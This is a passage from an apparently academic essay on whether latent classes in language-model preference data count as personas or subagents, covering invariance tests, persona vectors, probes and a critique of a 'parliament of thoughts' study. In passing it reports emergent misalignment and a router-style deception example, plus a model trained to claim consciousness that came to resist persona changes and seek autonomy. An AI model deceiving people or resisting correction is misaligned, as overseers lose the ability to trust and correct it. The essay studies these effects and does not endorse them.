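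Log-odds did not make every map more reliable. Huang and Cai required a reliability of at least 0.5 for single user remarks, and switching between probabilities and log-odds changed whether a model passed in 7 of 36 cases. On factual claims, OLMo-3 7B Think scored 0.64 in probabilities but −0.20 in log-odds. One possible reason is that log-odds magnify tiny differences near 0% and 100%. The change from 99.9% to 99.99% is only 0.09 percentage points, but it is 2.3 in log-odds, which is more than the change from 50% to 90%.

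The study also shows why wording and order need separate tests. In log-odds, the map of Apertus v1 8B had a reliability of 0.98 across two wordings of the user's opinion but only 0.09 across the two orders.

The same problem affects tests of direct effects. Suppose a position effect of 1 in log-odds raises one class's probability of choosing an option from 50% to 73% and another's from 90% to 96%. The effect is uniform in log-odds but non-uniform in percentage points. Log-odds are the natural choice for a study that uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the answers, decide how to treat probabilities very close to 0% or 100%, and report whether the other scale leads to the same conclusion.

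### How strict the standard should be

Psychometricians disagree about whether comparisons between groups require full invariance, and much of the dispute concerns surveys of values in different countries. In 2021, Christian Welzel and colleagues argued that researchers overstate the problem of non-invariance. In *Against the Mainstream*, a reply to their critics, they argue that failures of invariance arise arithmetically when groups have different averages on a scale with fixed ends. A choice rate also has fixed ends, at 0% and 100%, and Huang and Cai's results show that these limits can make a stable pattern look unstable.

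Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject several of Welzel's arguments as conceptually and statistically wrong. The two sides disagree, for example, about how a value relates to the answers that measure it. In a *reflective* model, the value causes the answers, so they should correlate in the same way in every group. In a *formative* model, the answers define the value, much as the prices of a basket of goods define a price index, and they need not correlate. Welzel and colleagues consider their value measures formative, but Meuleman and colleagues reply that this needs more theoretical justification.

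This part of the dispute is easier to settle for subagents because a subagent is supposed to help cause the choices, which makes the claim reflective. Someone who defends classes with unequal profiles as formative summaries of the answers gives up the claim that a subagent produced those answers.

Two-option questions may need a stricter standard than rating scales. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that a level of invariance sufficient for comparing group averages when questions have several ordered answers is not sufficient when they have only two. They recommend strict invariance, which in models of continuous traits also requires equal amounts of unexplained variation across groups. Noise causes the corresponding problem in choice data. If a class picks an option 88% of the time under one wording and 73% under another, the wording may have weakened the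 preference or only made the answers noisier. A useful intermediate model keeps the utilities equal across versions but multiplies them all by a separate factor in each version. For four versions, this adds only three parameters. If this model fits as well as one with free utilities, the classes have the same rankings throughout and the versions differ only in how reliably the answers follow them.

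In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt argues that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison. In survey data from 546,954 people in 39 countries, simple average scores for trust were practically indistinguishable at the country level from scores based on a more elaborate statistical model. In *GYROval*, language models similarly kept their order on its cultural scales across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale.

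How much invariance a study needs depends on its claim. A study can report that a language model chooses the patient's interests more often than the hospital's budget if the comparison comes out the same way under every reasonable wording. To report that the same class exists under each wording, the study must also show that the class's profile stays nearly the same. A workable standard might be that each class keeps its ranking in every version and that no choice probability changes by more than ten percentage points after correcting for position and labels. The researcher should write this standard down before collecting answers. The study can then list any questions that exceed the limit, so that readers who prefer a stricter standard can apply it.

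## What more is needed to call a class a subagent or persona

Suppose the patient class and the budget class have passed every test so far. Each class's ranking stays the same under all neutral wordings, orders and labels, its answers reverse when the question is reversed, and it predicts choices on a new subject. These are two stable patterns of choice, but a single chooser could produce both. For example, someone with one set of preferences may take an umbrella on wet days and sunglasses on dry days.

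A language model might likewise favour whatever the opening is about. Openings about a patient would lead to choices that help patients, and openings about finances to choices that save money. To test this, the researcher can add openings about other subjects, such as nurses' working hours or the hospital's carbon emissions. If each new subject produces a new ranking with that subject at the top, the two classes are two cases of one general rule. If the new openings still lead to one of the two original rankings, that rule is a poor explanation.

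### Different requirements for personas and subagents

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) define a persona as a stable profile that we can recognise again and interpret as a character, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They distinguish it from a role, which is shallower. In research they cite, language models convincingly played historical figures while their internal representations of which statements are true stayed largely the same. Those representations changed more in models that training had made broadly malicious. Similarly, an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed much deeper into the character does not.

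The patient class is therefore a persona only if its concern for patients is part of a wider character. That concern should also show when the model advises a worried relative or drafts a staffing memo, and the character should last through a conversation and return in later ones. The choices in the class should also be coherent. If the model approves any amount of spending to save one patient but refuses a cheap treatment that would save ten, the class has a stable profile, but it is hard to say what the class values.

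A subagent doesn't need beliefs or traits that anyone would recognise as a person's, so a part of the network that always pushed towards cheaper options could be one. But it must be a part of the system with its own influence on the choices, and a researcher can't establish that from the answers alone. They have to find the part and show that changing it changes the choices. Several subagents can also influence the same choice, whereas normally only one persona is active at a time.

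Neither label, "subagent" or "persona", implies the other. A language model could have many personas without subagents, if the same mechanism produced all of them, and it could have subagents that never appear as characters.

### When a summary of behavior is enough

On the *as-if* reading, the patient class only summarises behavior. After certain openings, the language model chooses as if it cared most about patients, but this doesn't show what is inside it. This reading is often enough for a study. For example, a hospital can use the class shares and profiles to estimate how often an AI system will put cost before treatment, without deciding whether anything in the system cares about money.

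Some philosophers go further and argue that having preferences consists in being well predicted by them. Beckmann and Butlin call this view interpretationism and describe how Goldstein and Lederman apply it to language models. On Goldstein and Lederman's account, we should attribute beliefs and desires to an entity when they predict its behavior well, as long as the attributions stay fairly simple and we do not divide the system too finely. The last condition matters for latent classes because a model with two choosers, each with fixed preferences, may predict the answers no better than a model with one chooser whose preferences depend on the topic. Interpretationism then gives no reason to count two choosers.

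The as-if reading is less useful to someone who wants to change the system. If a developer trains the model to give cost less weight, the developer cannot tell from the class profiles whether the patient class will change too, because that depends on how the model produces the two patterns.

### Looking for the class outside the questionnaire

Fitted utilities can predict choices and still have little effect on other behavior. In the competition experiment described earlier, language models did not work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. To be called a persona, a class should pass at least some tests of whether its utilities affect behavior other than choices, such as effort.

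Marks and colleagues report a promising one. They wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it prefers and a task it strongly disfavours, and said that a coin flip would decide between them. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. In one example, the model wrote the result that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 variants, which also switched the task assigned to heads. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model mostly gave the two results about equal probability.

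A study of latent classes could use the same test. After each opening, a coin toss would decide between a policy that the patient class favours and one that the budget class favours. If the predicted result tends to match the class's preference, that preference extends beyond answers to direct questions. This is still a short text test, so open-ended tasks such as planning a ward or negotiating with a supplier would add considerable evidence.

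Sounding like a character in such tasks is not enough. *ANIMASK* (2026) replayed forty books and scripts with six language models playing the characters. The personas persisted throughout, but the replays drifted from the original stories in a common direction. It then removed the persona at individual decisions to see what the persona had changed. The model's default behavior already covered most of what the persona specified, and where the two differed, the default limited what the character did.

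Someone testing the patient class should therefore run every open-ended task both with and without the opening that evokes the class. If the model also protects the patient without the opening, the outcome is not evidence for the class, even when the text reads as if a devoted doctor wrote it.

### What the persona selection model explains

In the persona selection model, the Assistant is one of many characters that a language model can play. Marks and colleagues argue that each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. This explains *emergent misalignment*, in which training a language model to write insecure code makes it express a wish to harm people, since someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious. The effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions.

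The same reasoning suggests a demanding test for a persona. If the patient class is a character, a little training on its choices about hospitals should also bring out the character's traits in unrelated areas, perhaps more patience with a confused user. If the training changes only choices about hospitals, the class is probably narrower than a character.

The model also allows other explanations for inconsistent answers. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that the equation was correct, replied that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the language model was trying to combine two expectations about one character: that the character answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions like this, and that the character is knowledgeable. A mixture model could sort such answers into two classes, but neither class would be a separate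 persona.

How much of an AI system's behavior personas explain is an open question. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where its *agency*, the pursuit of goals, might lie:

- On the *operating system* view, the language model only runs the simulation, and all goals belong to the simulated characters.
- On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the language model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask.
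- On the *router* view, a simple mechanism learned in training selects which persona appears, and this selection can serve a goal that no persona has.

They illustrate the router view with a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice as a liar, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the system is deceptive, but no persona lies. A latent class analysis might find an Alice class and a Bob class and still miss the mechanism that chooses between them, which produces the deception.

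The coin-flip results are consistent with either view. The preference appeared while the model was continuing the user's message, not in the Assistant's replies. The language model itself could have acquired the preference, or the Assistant's traits could carry over into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues remain unsure how complete their account is.

### Persona vectors and the case for separate minds

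A language model's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can treat them as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions, called *persona vectors*, correspond to traits such as malice. Adding a persona vector to the activations, which researchers call *steering*, makes the model show more of the trait.

Beckmann and Butlin organise the evidence on persona vectors around three hypotheses. The first is that a single direction can change behavior in almost every context, and emergent misalignment is good evidence for it. The second is that a few directions are enough to describe most characters. In a study they review, researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and measured how the activations varied. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in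 Llama 3.3 70B.

The third hypothesis is that characters fall into separate regions of this space, and that a model tends to enter one of these regions and stay there. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for an assistant region, an "evil" region and perhaps one for "Aura", a character who claims to be conscious. For example, training a model on bad medical advice moves it in nearly the same malicious direction as training it on dangerous sports advice.

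Latent class analysis has a similar weakness, because openings may differ by degree instead of falling into groups. With an open model, a researcher can measure the activations after each opening and check whether they cluster and whether the clusters match the questionnaire classes. Agreement between such different measurements would be much better evidence of separate personas than a lower BIC.

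Persona vectors can also be used to study how a character persists. A language model stores some of its activations for every token and uses them to produce later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had become Aura and edited only the stored activations for the model's own replies, moving them about 15% towards the Assistant and leaving the text unchanged. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. On 12 further questions, the edit lowered the average rating of how Aura-like the answers were from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

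The stored activations therefore help carry the character forward. But running the same model on the same text recreates them almost exactly, so they are not a hidden memory. In a second experiment, the persona seemed inactive while the model read the user's messages, so it apparently returns with each reply instead of running continuously. Both experiments are preliminary and use one model and one kind of conversation.

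Beckmann and Butlin use this research to ask which entities, if any, we should count as minds. They consider three answers to be serious candidates:

- One mind lasts for as long as one model runs a conversation.
- A new mind begins whenever the persona changes within a conversation.
- Each persona of a model is one mind that appears in many conversations.

Personas are good candidates because they have more coherent values than a whole conversation, which can start with a helpful assistant and end with a malicious one. But the new persona still has access to everything that happened before the change. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain, but whom we still regard as one person. The third answer has the opposite problem, because two conversations with the same persona share no memories. Beckmann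 and Butlin do not choose between the three answers. A study of latent classes would have to show that the classes qualify as personas before it could begin to argue that they are separate minds.

### Different preferences from the same machinery

If the patient and budget classes rank policies in opposite ways, that may not mean a separate part of the network produces each ranking. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far against that inference.

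They showed Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which ranged from mathematics problems to harmful requests, and had it choose which one to complete. They fitted utilities to the choices and trained a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts a task's utility from the model's activations after it has read the task:

predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a constant. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the real utilities. The team trained this probe only on the default Assistant, then applied it to six other personas created with prompts: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, Aura, and an evil character called Damien Kross.

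The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. If the probe only tracked the Assistant's preferences, its predictions for the evil persona should have had a similar correlation with that persona's own utilities. Instead, they correlated at +0.24. The team also trained a probe on each of the seven personas and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the tested persona's choices better than the training persona's utilities did.

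This is possible because a persona can change x while w stays the same. Suppose there is a single activation, with a value of −2 for writing a phishing email and +2 for writing a birthday poem under the Assistant, and +1 and −1 under the evil persona. The same formula then ranks the poem first for the Assistant and the email first for the evil persona. Questionnaire answers would fall into two opposite classes, even though the model would be using one scale to represent how much the current persona favours each task.

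Steering gave stronger evidence because it tests cause and effect. The team added the Assistant's direction w to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive setting raised the probability of choosing the steered task from about 5% to 95%, averaged over the six personas. A random direction had no effect when tested on the Assistant.

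The evil persona chose harmless tasks when the researchers steered towards them, which suggests that the direction represents more than obedience to the persona prompt. If it represented only obedience, steering should push the persona towards harmful tasks whichever task the researchers select. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, such as steering making a task more salient in the prompt.

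The sharing is also far from complete. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. When the team tested probes from one non-Assistant persona on another, the predictions correlated at 0.43 with the second persona's utilities but at 0.67 with the first's. Steering did not produce a comparable effect in Qwen 3.5 122B, and probes did not transfer between that model's Assistant and a version trained to be a sadist (correlations of −0.10 and +0.05). Probes did transfer to 11 characters that other researchers had trained into Llama 3.1 8B. Personas created by training may therefore have more machinery of their own than prompted ones, at least in some models.

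In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result by another method. They broke the activations of Gemma 3 4B into thousands of components, called features, and compared the Assistant, four role-play personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and characters in stories. After filtering, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the role-play personas at the three depths they examined, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the story characters. Much of the Assistant seems to remain even when the model plays a dog.

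To show that two classes have separate mechanisms, a researcher would need one intervention that changes the patient class's choices but not the budget class's, and another that does the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation, and they use the same logic when different brain injuries impair different abilities.

### The claim of separate personality subnetworks

In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that personas correspond to separable parts of a network. They run a small set of texts typical of one persona through a model and score each weight by its size and by how strongly the texts activate its input. They keep the highest-scoring weights and switch off the rest, often 60% of the weights in the layers they prune. The pattern of remaining weights is called a *mask*.

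The masks do change behavior. On a test of power-seeking answers, Llama 2 13B matched the target persona 41% of the time when a prompt described that persona and 56.5% of the time with the best mask. But masks for opposite personality traits, such as introversion and extraversion, differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average. So the subnetworks are nearly identical, which fits a shared mechanism with small adjustments at least as well as it fits separate parts.

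A second version of the method produces more distinct masks, partly because it never puts the same weight in the masks of two opposing personas. This may be a good way to control a model, but the resulting separation is not evidence of how the model was organised beforehand.

Ye and colleagues also tested cause and effect by restoring, one layer at a time, the weights that a mask had removed from Llama 3 8B. The model originally scored as outgoing and organised on a Myers–Briggs personality questionnaire, and the mask made it score as reserved and spontaneous. Restoring one component near the start of the network changed its answers from 15 spontaneous and 4 organised to 6 spontaneous and 13 organised, whereas restoring an attention component in the first layer made little difference.

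This shows that the missing weights in certain layers matter, but not that the full model uses the remaining weights as a separate unit when it acts reserved, since removing weights can itself create new behavior. A useful control would be two masks made from different texts for the same persona. If those masks also differ by about 1%, the difference between introversion and extraversion may just be sampling noise.

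### How subagents could combine

Shared machinery does not rule out subagents, which might use the same components and still pull in different directions. The rule that Lee and colleagues prefer for combining subagents multiplies their probability distributions, each raised to the power of its weight. For a choice between two options, this amounts to averaging the log-odds:

group's log-odds = β₁ × (first subagent's log-odds) + β₂ × (second subagent's log-odds)

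where β₁ and β₂ are weights that add up to 1. Suppose a patient subagent favours option i with log-odds of 3, a budget subagent opposes it with log-odds of −1, and the weights are equal. The group then has log-odds of 1 and picks i 73% of the time. In a class mixture, where one of the two decides each time, the figure would be 61%.

This has an awkward consequence for latent class analysis. If both subagents follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so does the group, with utilities

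θᵢ = β₁θᵢ₁ + β₂θᵢ₂

Two subagents could contribute to every answer and a single-preference model could still fit the choices perfectly, in which case the analysis would find only one class. A good fit for several classes also cannot show that subagents act together in a "parliament of thoughts".

Subagents that act together could still be detected if the opening changed their weights. The utilities would then move along a straight line between the two subagents' rankings, which is a version of the continuous model introduced earlier as an alternative to latent classes. Evidence that openings differ by degree would therefore count against two separate classes but fit two subagents with varying influence rather well.

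However, it is easy to find a mathematical division into subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents. For example, a model that picks i 70% of the time could combine, with equal weights, subagents that pick it 90% and 38% of the time, or subagents that pick it 99% and 5% of the time. Nothing in the choices favors either division.

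In their theory, a subagent benefits from joining a group if the group's choices suit it better than its own would. With only two outcomes, two subagents with different probabilities can never both benefit, because the group's probability lies between theirs and at least one gets its favourite less often than if it had decided alone. With three or more outcomes, all members can gain, although some sets of subagents are incompatible whatever their weights. Forced choices between two options therefore can't test for the stable coalitions the theory describes.

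Lee and colleagues say that their subagents need not correspond to any circuit or persona in a real model. Their results limit what subagents could do, but finding one still requires evidence from inside the model.

### When wording is supposed to change the persona

A serious objection to the whole procedure is that wording brings out personas, so a test that rejects any class that depends on wording will reject every persona. For example, the persona selection model predicts that a language model could become a cautious doctor when it reads a medical record and a bold trader when it reads a stock report, but the test would reject both personas.

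Researchers can answer this objection by separating two kinds of text before collecting any data. They deliberately vary the text meant to evoke a persona, and expect it to change the answers. They require invariance only under neutral changes, such as reordering the options, relabeling them or paraphrasing the instruction. For example, a study could combine a nurse's diary, an accountant's memo and, as a control, a description of the weather with eight neutral versions of each question. The diary should lead to the patient class in all eight versions, and the class should have nearly the same profile each time.

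Danilov and colleagues applied the same principle to features inside the network. They changed "You are" in their persona prompts to "You're" or "Respond as", and discarded features that stopped responding consistently. The remaining features are more likely to represent the persona than the exact phrase.

The planned text also must not state the choices being tested. If the prompt tells the model to put patients first, a class that favors patients shows only that the model followed the instruction. Gilg and colleagues' persona prompts mostly have this problem. The mathematician's prompt, for instance, describes a love of proofs and impatience with creative writing. Such prompts are acceptable in a study of how a model represents preferences, but choices that match them would be weak evidence that the model has a persona of its own. It is better to use text that implies a character and then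 test choices the text doesn't mention. In a study that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers trained a language model on only 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious. The model also came to resist changes to its persona and to express a desire for more autonomy.

Sometimes a change that the researcher considered neutral affects class membership. For instance, a formal instruction might produce the budget class more often than a casual one, while both class profiles stay the same. The researcher can propose as a new hypothesis that formality evokes an accountant persona, and test this on fresh data, with other formal and casual texts and with open-ended tasks. Until then, the effect counts as an unexplained influence of wording.

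The evidence that each label needs is as follows:

| Label | Evidence needed | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Latent class | Several sets of utilities fit better than every serious rival with one set | Data simulated from a rival show the same gain in fit |
| Stable preference about content | The ranking survives neutral changes and reversed questions, and predicts new choices | The ranking follows position, labels or length |
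| Role | Text about a character leads to choices that suit the character | The choices are the same without the text |
| Persona | The same values appear in other tasks and open-ended behavior, fit together, last through a conversation and return in later ones | The change is limited to matters that the text mentions |
| Subagent | The researcher can identify a part of the system with its own preferences, and changing that part changes the choices as those preferences predict | The supposed parts exist only in the fitted model, or no intervention affects one without the other |
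| Separate mind | The class is a persona, and there is a good argument for counting minds by persona | The conversation or the whole model is a better unit |

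## The checks applied to a published finding of several preference orderings

Chawla and colleagues reported several preference orderings in language models, and they describe their data collection, statistical model and controls in enough detail to apply these checks. They studied seven open-weight language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks: judging jokes, choosing which pedestrian a self-driving car should sacrifice, comparing the populations of American cities, and comparing the half-lives of radioactive isotopes. Each task had 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. They showed every pair in both orders and under four wordings, two of which gave the model a role such as professional comedian, and labelled the options with random letters.

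### The intransitivity test and the mixture model

A chooser with one ordering can produce a few cycles by chance, so Chawla and colleagues needed a test that allows for noise. They used *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. With rates of 70% and 60%, for example, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. Any model with one set of utilities meets this condition if the win rate depends only on the gap in utility and rises with it.

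The test has four steps:

1. Average each item's win rates against all the other items. This average is its Borda count.
2. Fit a rising curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the gap between the two Borda counts.
3. Simulate 1,000 data sets from that curve, with the same number of comparisons as the real data.
4. Compare the average shortfall from strong transitivity in the real and simulated data.

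The team ran the test separately for each combination of wording and order, giving eight conditions per model and task. The published results cover 27 of the 28 model-task pairs, leaving out Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in all 216 conditions. The median excess across a pair's eight conditions ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas.

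They then fitted a mixture of up to five classes, each with its own utilities and its own guessing rate αₖ:

P(i over j) = Σₖ wₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

They summarise the result as an effective number of classes, which accounts for each class's share. Five equal classes count as 5, while one dominant class and four tiny ones count as little more than 1. On the moral dilemmas this number ranged from 1.00 to 4.89. Gemma 4 31B had a single class, which saved children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals.

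### The case for a "parliament of thoughts"

Several results support the view that the choices combine different orderings. The intransitivity appears in every published combination of model, task, wording and order. The mixture model can also detect when there is only one class. It found only one in Gemma 4 31B, and it recovered the ordering almost perfectly from simulated data that contained a single ordering.

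The classes also help with prediction. Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their win rates from the rest. The mixture did as well as or better than the single-ordering models in most cases. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas, where the fitted mixtures also tended to have several classes.

Fitting the mixture to people's votes on the same moral dilemmas gave three classes. The largest (59%) protected the vulnerable much as Gemma 4 31B did, and the two rankings correlated at 0.68. The second (26%) favoured doctors, executives and people who obeyed the crossing signal. A language model trained on human writing could plausibly pick up more than one of these views. An average can hide them, so two models with similar overall rankings may have classes that disagree.

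Chawla and colleagues interpret the choices as if a parliament had made them. In their view, the choices resemble voting more than deliberation by a single individual. They state that the intransitivity left after their controls does not show what caused it, and they don't claim to have found the voters inside the network.

### One ordering with uneven noise

The intransitivity test rules out one set of utilities with the same noise for every item. It does not rule out one set of utilities with more noise for some items than for others. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives the formula for this case, in which each option has a mean μ and its own standard deviation s:

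P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(sᵢ² + sⱼ²))

A language model with a single ordering can fail strong transitivity if its estimate for one option is much more uncertain than the others. Suppose a model compares three cities by size. Its estimate for Denver has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while its estimates for the other two have means of 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. It ranks Denver above the second city 57% of the time and the second above the third 76% of the time. Strong transitivity then requires it to rank Denver above the third at least 76% of the time, but it does so only 63% of the time.

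A model with uneven noise is a serious rival to the mixture because researchers already use it. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) followed the method of *Utility Engineering* and fitted a mean and a spread for each of 144 scenarios to 102,960 answers. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with Bradley–Terry models, with and without guessing. The mixture should also be compared with a model of uneven noise and, separately, with one of correlated noise.

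A single rule that considers several attributes, like the earlier one for price and quality, is another rival explanation. Of the 330 cycles Song and colleagues found in choices between gambles, 222 ran in the direction such a rule predicts. Each item in the moral dilemmas also combines two attributes, a type of pedestrian and a crossing signal. A language model might compare the pedestrians' ages first and consider the signal only when the ages are similar.

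The cycles could also be modelled directly. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) describes a method that splits pairwise preferences into a part that follows one ranking and a part made of three-item cycles, then searches for the fewest cycles that explain the second part. The method was developed for numerical comparisons, such as winning margins, but it could be applied to the log-odds of the win rates. If most violations involve a few items, one ranking and a few cycles might predict the choices as well as five classes with 49 free utilities each.

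The test also assumes that equal gaps in Borda count mean equal win rates, which Chawla and colleagues justify for utilities that lie close together. The assumption fails when utilities are spread out, even for a chooser that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If utilities run evenly from −5 to 5, a Borda gap of 0.06 corresponds to a win rate of about 73% near the top of the ranking and 65% in the middle. This could make the simulated shortfall too large or too small. Running the test on data simulated from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to each task would show how often it gives a false positive.

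### Intransitivity without classes

If several orderings caused the intransitivity, the cases with more of it should generally have more classes. The published results do not follow that pattern:

| Language model and task | Median excess shortfall | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 0.077 | About 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 0.041 | About 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 0.033 | 1.00 |
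| Gemma 3 12B, city populations | 0.024 | About 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, city populations | 0.017 | About 3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, city populations | 0.017 | 2.18 |

The first row may reflect a failure to detect classes, because the mixture model recovers classes poorly when guessing dominates, and OLMo 3 7B seems to know little about half-lives. That explanation is less convincing for Gemma 4 31B, whose moral ranking is clear. Something other than classes probably makes Gemma's choices intransitive, and it may also contribute to intransitivity in the models that do have several classes.

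Win counts can also show whether classes could explain the data at all. The limit on mixtures that Song and colleagues checked applies to any three options, so 50 items give 19,600 triples to check. Clear violations would mean that no number of classes can reproduce the data exactly. With more than five items, finding no violations proves less, because a mixture must also meet other conditions.

### The fixed-order control

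The several preference orderings persist within each wording and presentation order. Their persistence within each wording is strong evidence against a wording artifact, since a test that uses only one wording cannot mix the orderings of several. Fixing the presentation order, however, has an unfortunate side effect.

In each fixed-order condition, the item that comes earlier in the study's list always appears first, or always appears second. Suppose a language model ranks C above B and B above A, with a gap of 0.7 in log-odds between neighbours, and has a position effect of 1 in favour of the first option. If the list runs A, B, C and the earlier item always appears first, this control turns the consistent ordering into a cycle, because the model chooses A over B 57% of the time, B over C 57%, and C over A 60%.

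Averaging the two orders avoids this when the position effect is constant, because the averaged win rate still rises with the gap in utility. The pooled data have this protection, but they mix four wordings, so wording could produce the excess there while position produces it in the fixed-order conditions. Chawla and colleagues define an order-averaged version of their data. Applying the test to that version separately for each wording would address both problems.

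### Wordings and roles pooled in one fit

The more important gap is that Chawla and colleagues do not report refitting the mixture within each condition, although they repeated the intransitivity test there. The published classes come from data that pool all four wordings, so a class could consist largely of answers to one of them.

Half of the answers come from prompts that give the model a role. A comedian's taste in jokes may differ from the model's default, and earlier sections treated such a role as a different question. If the role changes the ordering, the pooled data would contain two orderings, each with a share of about 50%, because of how the researchers designed the prompts.

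The two neutral instructions could also matter. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between numbers, first names and invented city names under 50 paraphrases of one question. Some tendencies were strong overall. For example, models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. But paraphrases switched some tendencies on or off, usually for no reason that Blumer and colleagues could identify from the text. Pooling answers to such paraphrases could easily produce latent classes.

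The published class shares allow a rough check for an effect of wording. If each of the four wordings produced a single ordering, the shares would be close to multiples of 25%. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations, two classes have shares of 29% and 12%, which fit this pattern poorly. This is only weak evidence against an effect of wording, because each wording may produce a mixture of orderings.

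Cross-validation does not test whether the classes carry over to new wordings, because it holds out whole pairs of items and every wording appears in both the training data and the test data. If the role produces its own ordering of jokes, that ordering will also help predict the held-out pairs of jokes. Holding out one wording at a time would test whether the classes carry over.

The comparison in the cross-validation could also be fairer. A mixture can beat a Bradley–Terry model because it allows a more flexible curve from utility to win rate, even if all its classes rank the items the same way. Chawla and colleagues already have a flexible single-ordering model, the rising curve from their intransitivity test. They could use it to predict the held-out pairs, with Borda counts calculated from the training pairs alone.

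### Letters drawn once per pair

Chawla and colleagues write that they replaced the labels with randomly sampled letters when they queried the models, which could mean fresh letters for every call. The algorithm in their paper draws two letters for each pair, then uses them for all four wordings, both orders and every repeat. If the code follows the algorithm, a model's preference for one letter does not average out within a pair.

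Take three items that the language model likes equally, and suppose it picks the preferred letter in each pair 70% of the time. If the letters stay with the items, each of the three comparisons has a winner that depends only on the draw, and there are eight equally likely results:

| Result of the letter draw | Number of draws out of 8 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One item wins both its comparisons, another wins one, the third wins none | 6 | A consistent ranking |
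| Each item wins one comparison | 2 | A cycle |

A quarter of the random assignments therefore produce a cycle, although the model has no preference among the items. In a cycle, A beats C only 30% of the time when strong transitivity requires 70%, a shortfall of 0.4. The average shortfall over the eight assignments is 0.1, slightly more than the largest median excess in the study. A letter preference of 55% would give an average of 0.025, more than the excess on jokes in four of the seven models. Real items are not all equally liked, so the actual effect should be smaller.

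The algorithm does not make clear whether the letters stay with the items or with the positions. If they stay with the positions, swapping the order also swaps the letters, and any letter effect largely cancels in the pooled data. It does not cancel in the fixed-order conditions, where each item in a pair keeps the same letter whether letters follow items or positions. The intransitivity that persists in those conditions is therefore not evidence against a letter effect. Chawla and colleagues describe a control with fixed letter conditions, but they concentrated on wording and order instead. A record of the letters in each call would show how they were assigned.

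Some letter preference is likely. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that small models favoured the label "A", and favoured "I" when both were available, probably because both letters often begin English sentences. If Chawla and colleagues drew from the whole alphabet, about 15% of their pairs would include "A" or "I". Removing such letters does not remove all bias, because without them the models in the 2023 study relied more on the order of the options.

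The effect also varies between models. In *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral fables, GPT-4o showed almost no bias towards particular answer choices, while Llama 3.3 seemed to favour the second. *GYROval* describes such biases as specific to each model and not to its family, so the stable rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found in GPT-4o under different labels do not show that the seven open models are free of them.

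However, letters are unlikely to explain the gains in prediction. Each pair has its own random letters, so a letter effect in one pair contains no information about another, and a class that fits such effects should predict held-out pairs worse. The gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives must come from something that items share across pairs, such as several orderings, uneven noise or the wrong curve.

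### Cities and isotopes as controls

City populations and half-lives each have one correct order, so they can serve as controls. On city populations, three of the seven models had a single class, and the other four had effective numbers of classes between 2.18 and 4.86. On half-lives, three models had one class, and the other four had effective numbers up to 4.48. Several classes therefore appeared in eight of the 14 combinations of model and task.

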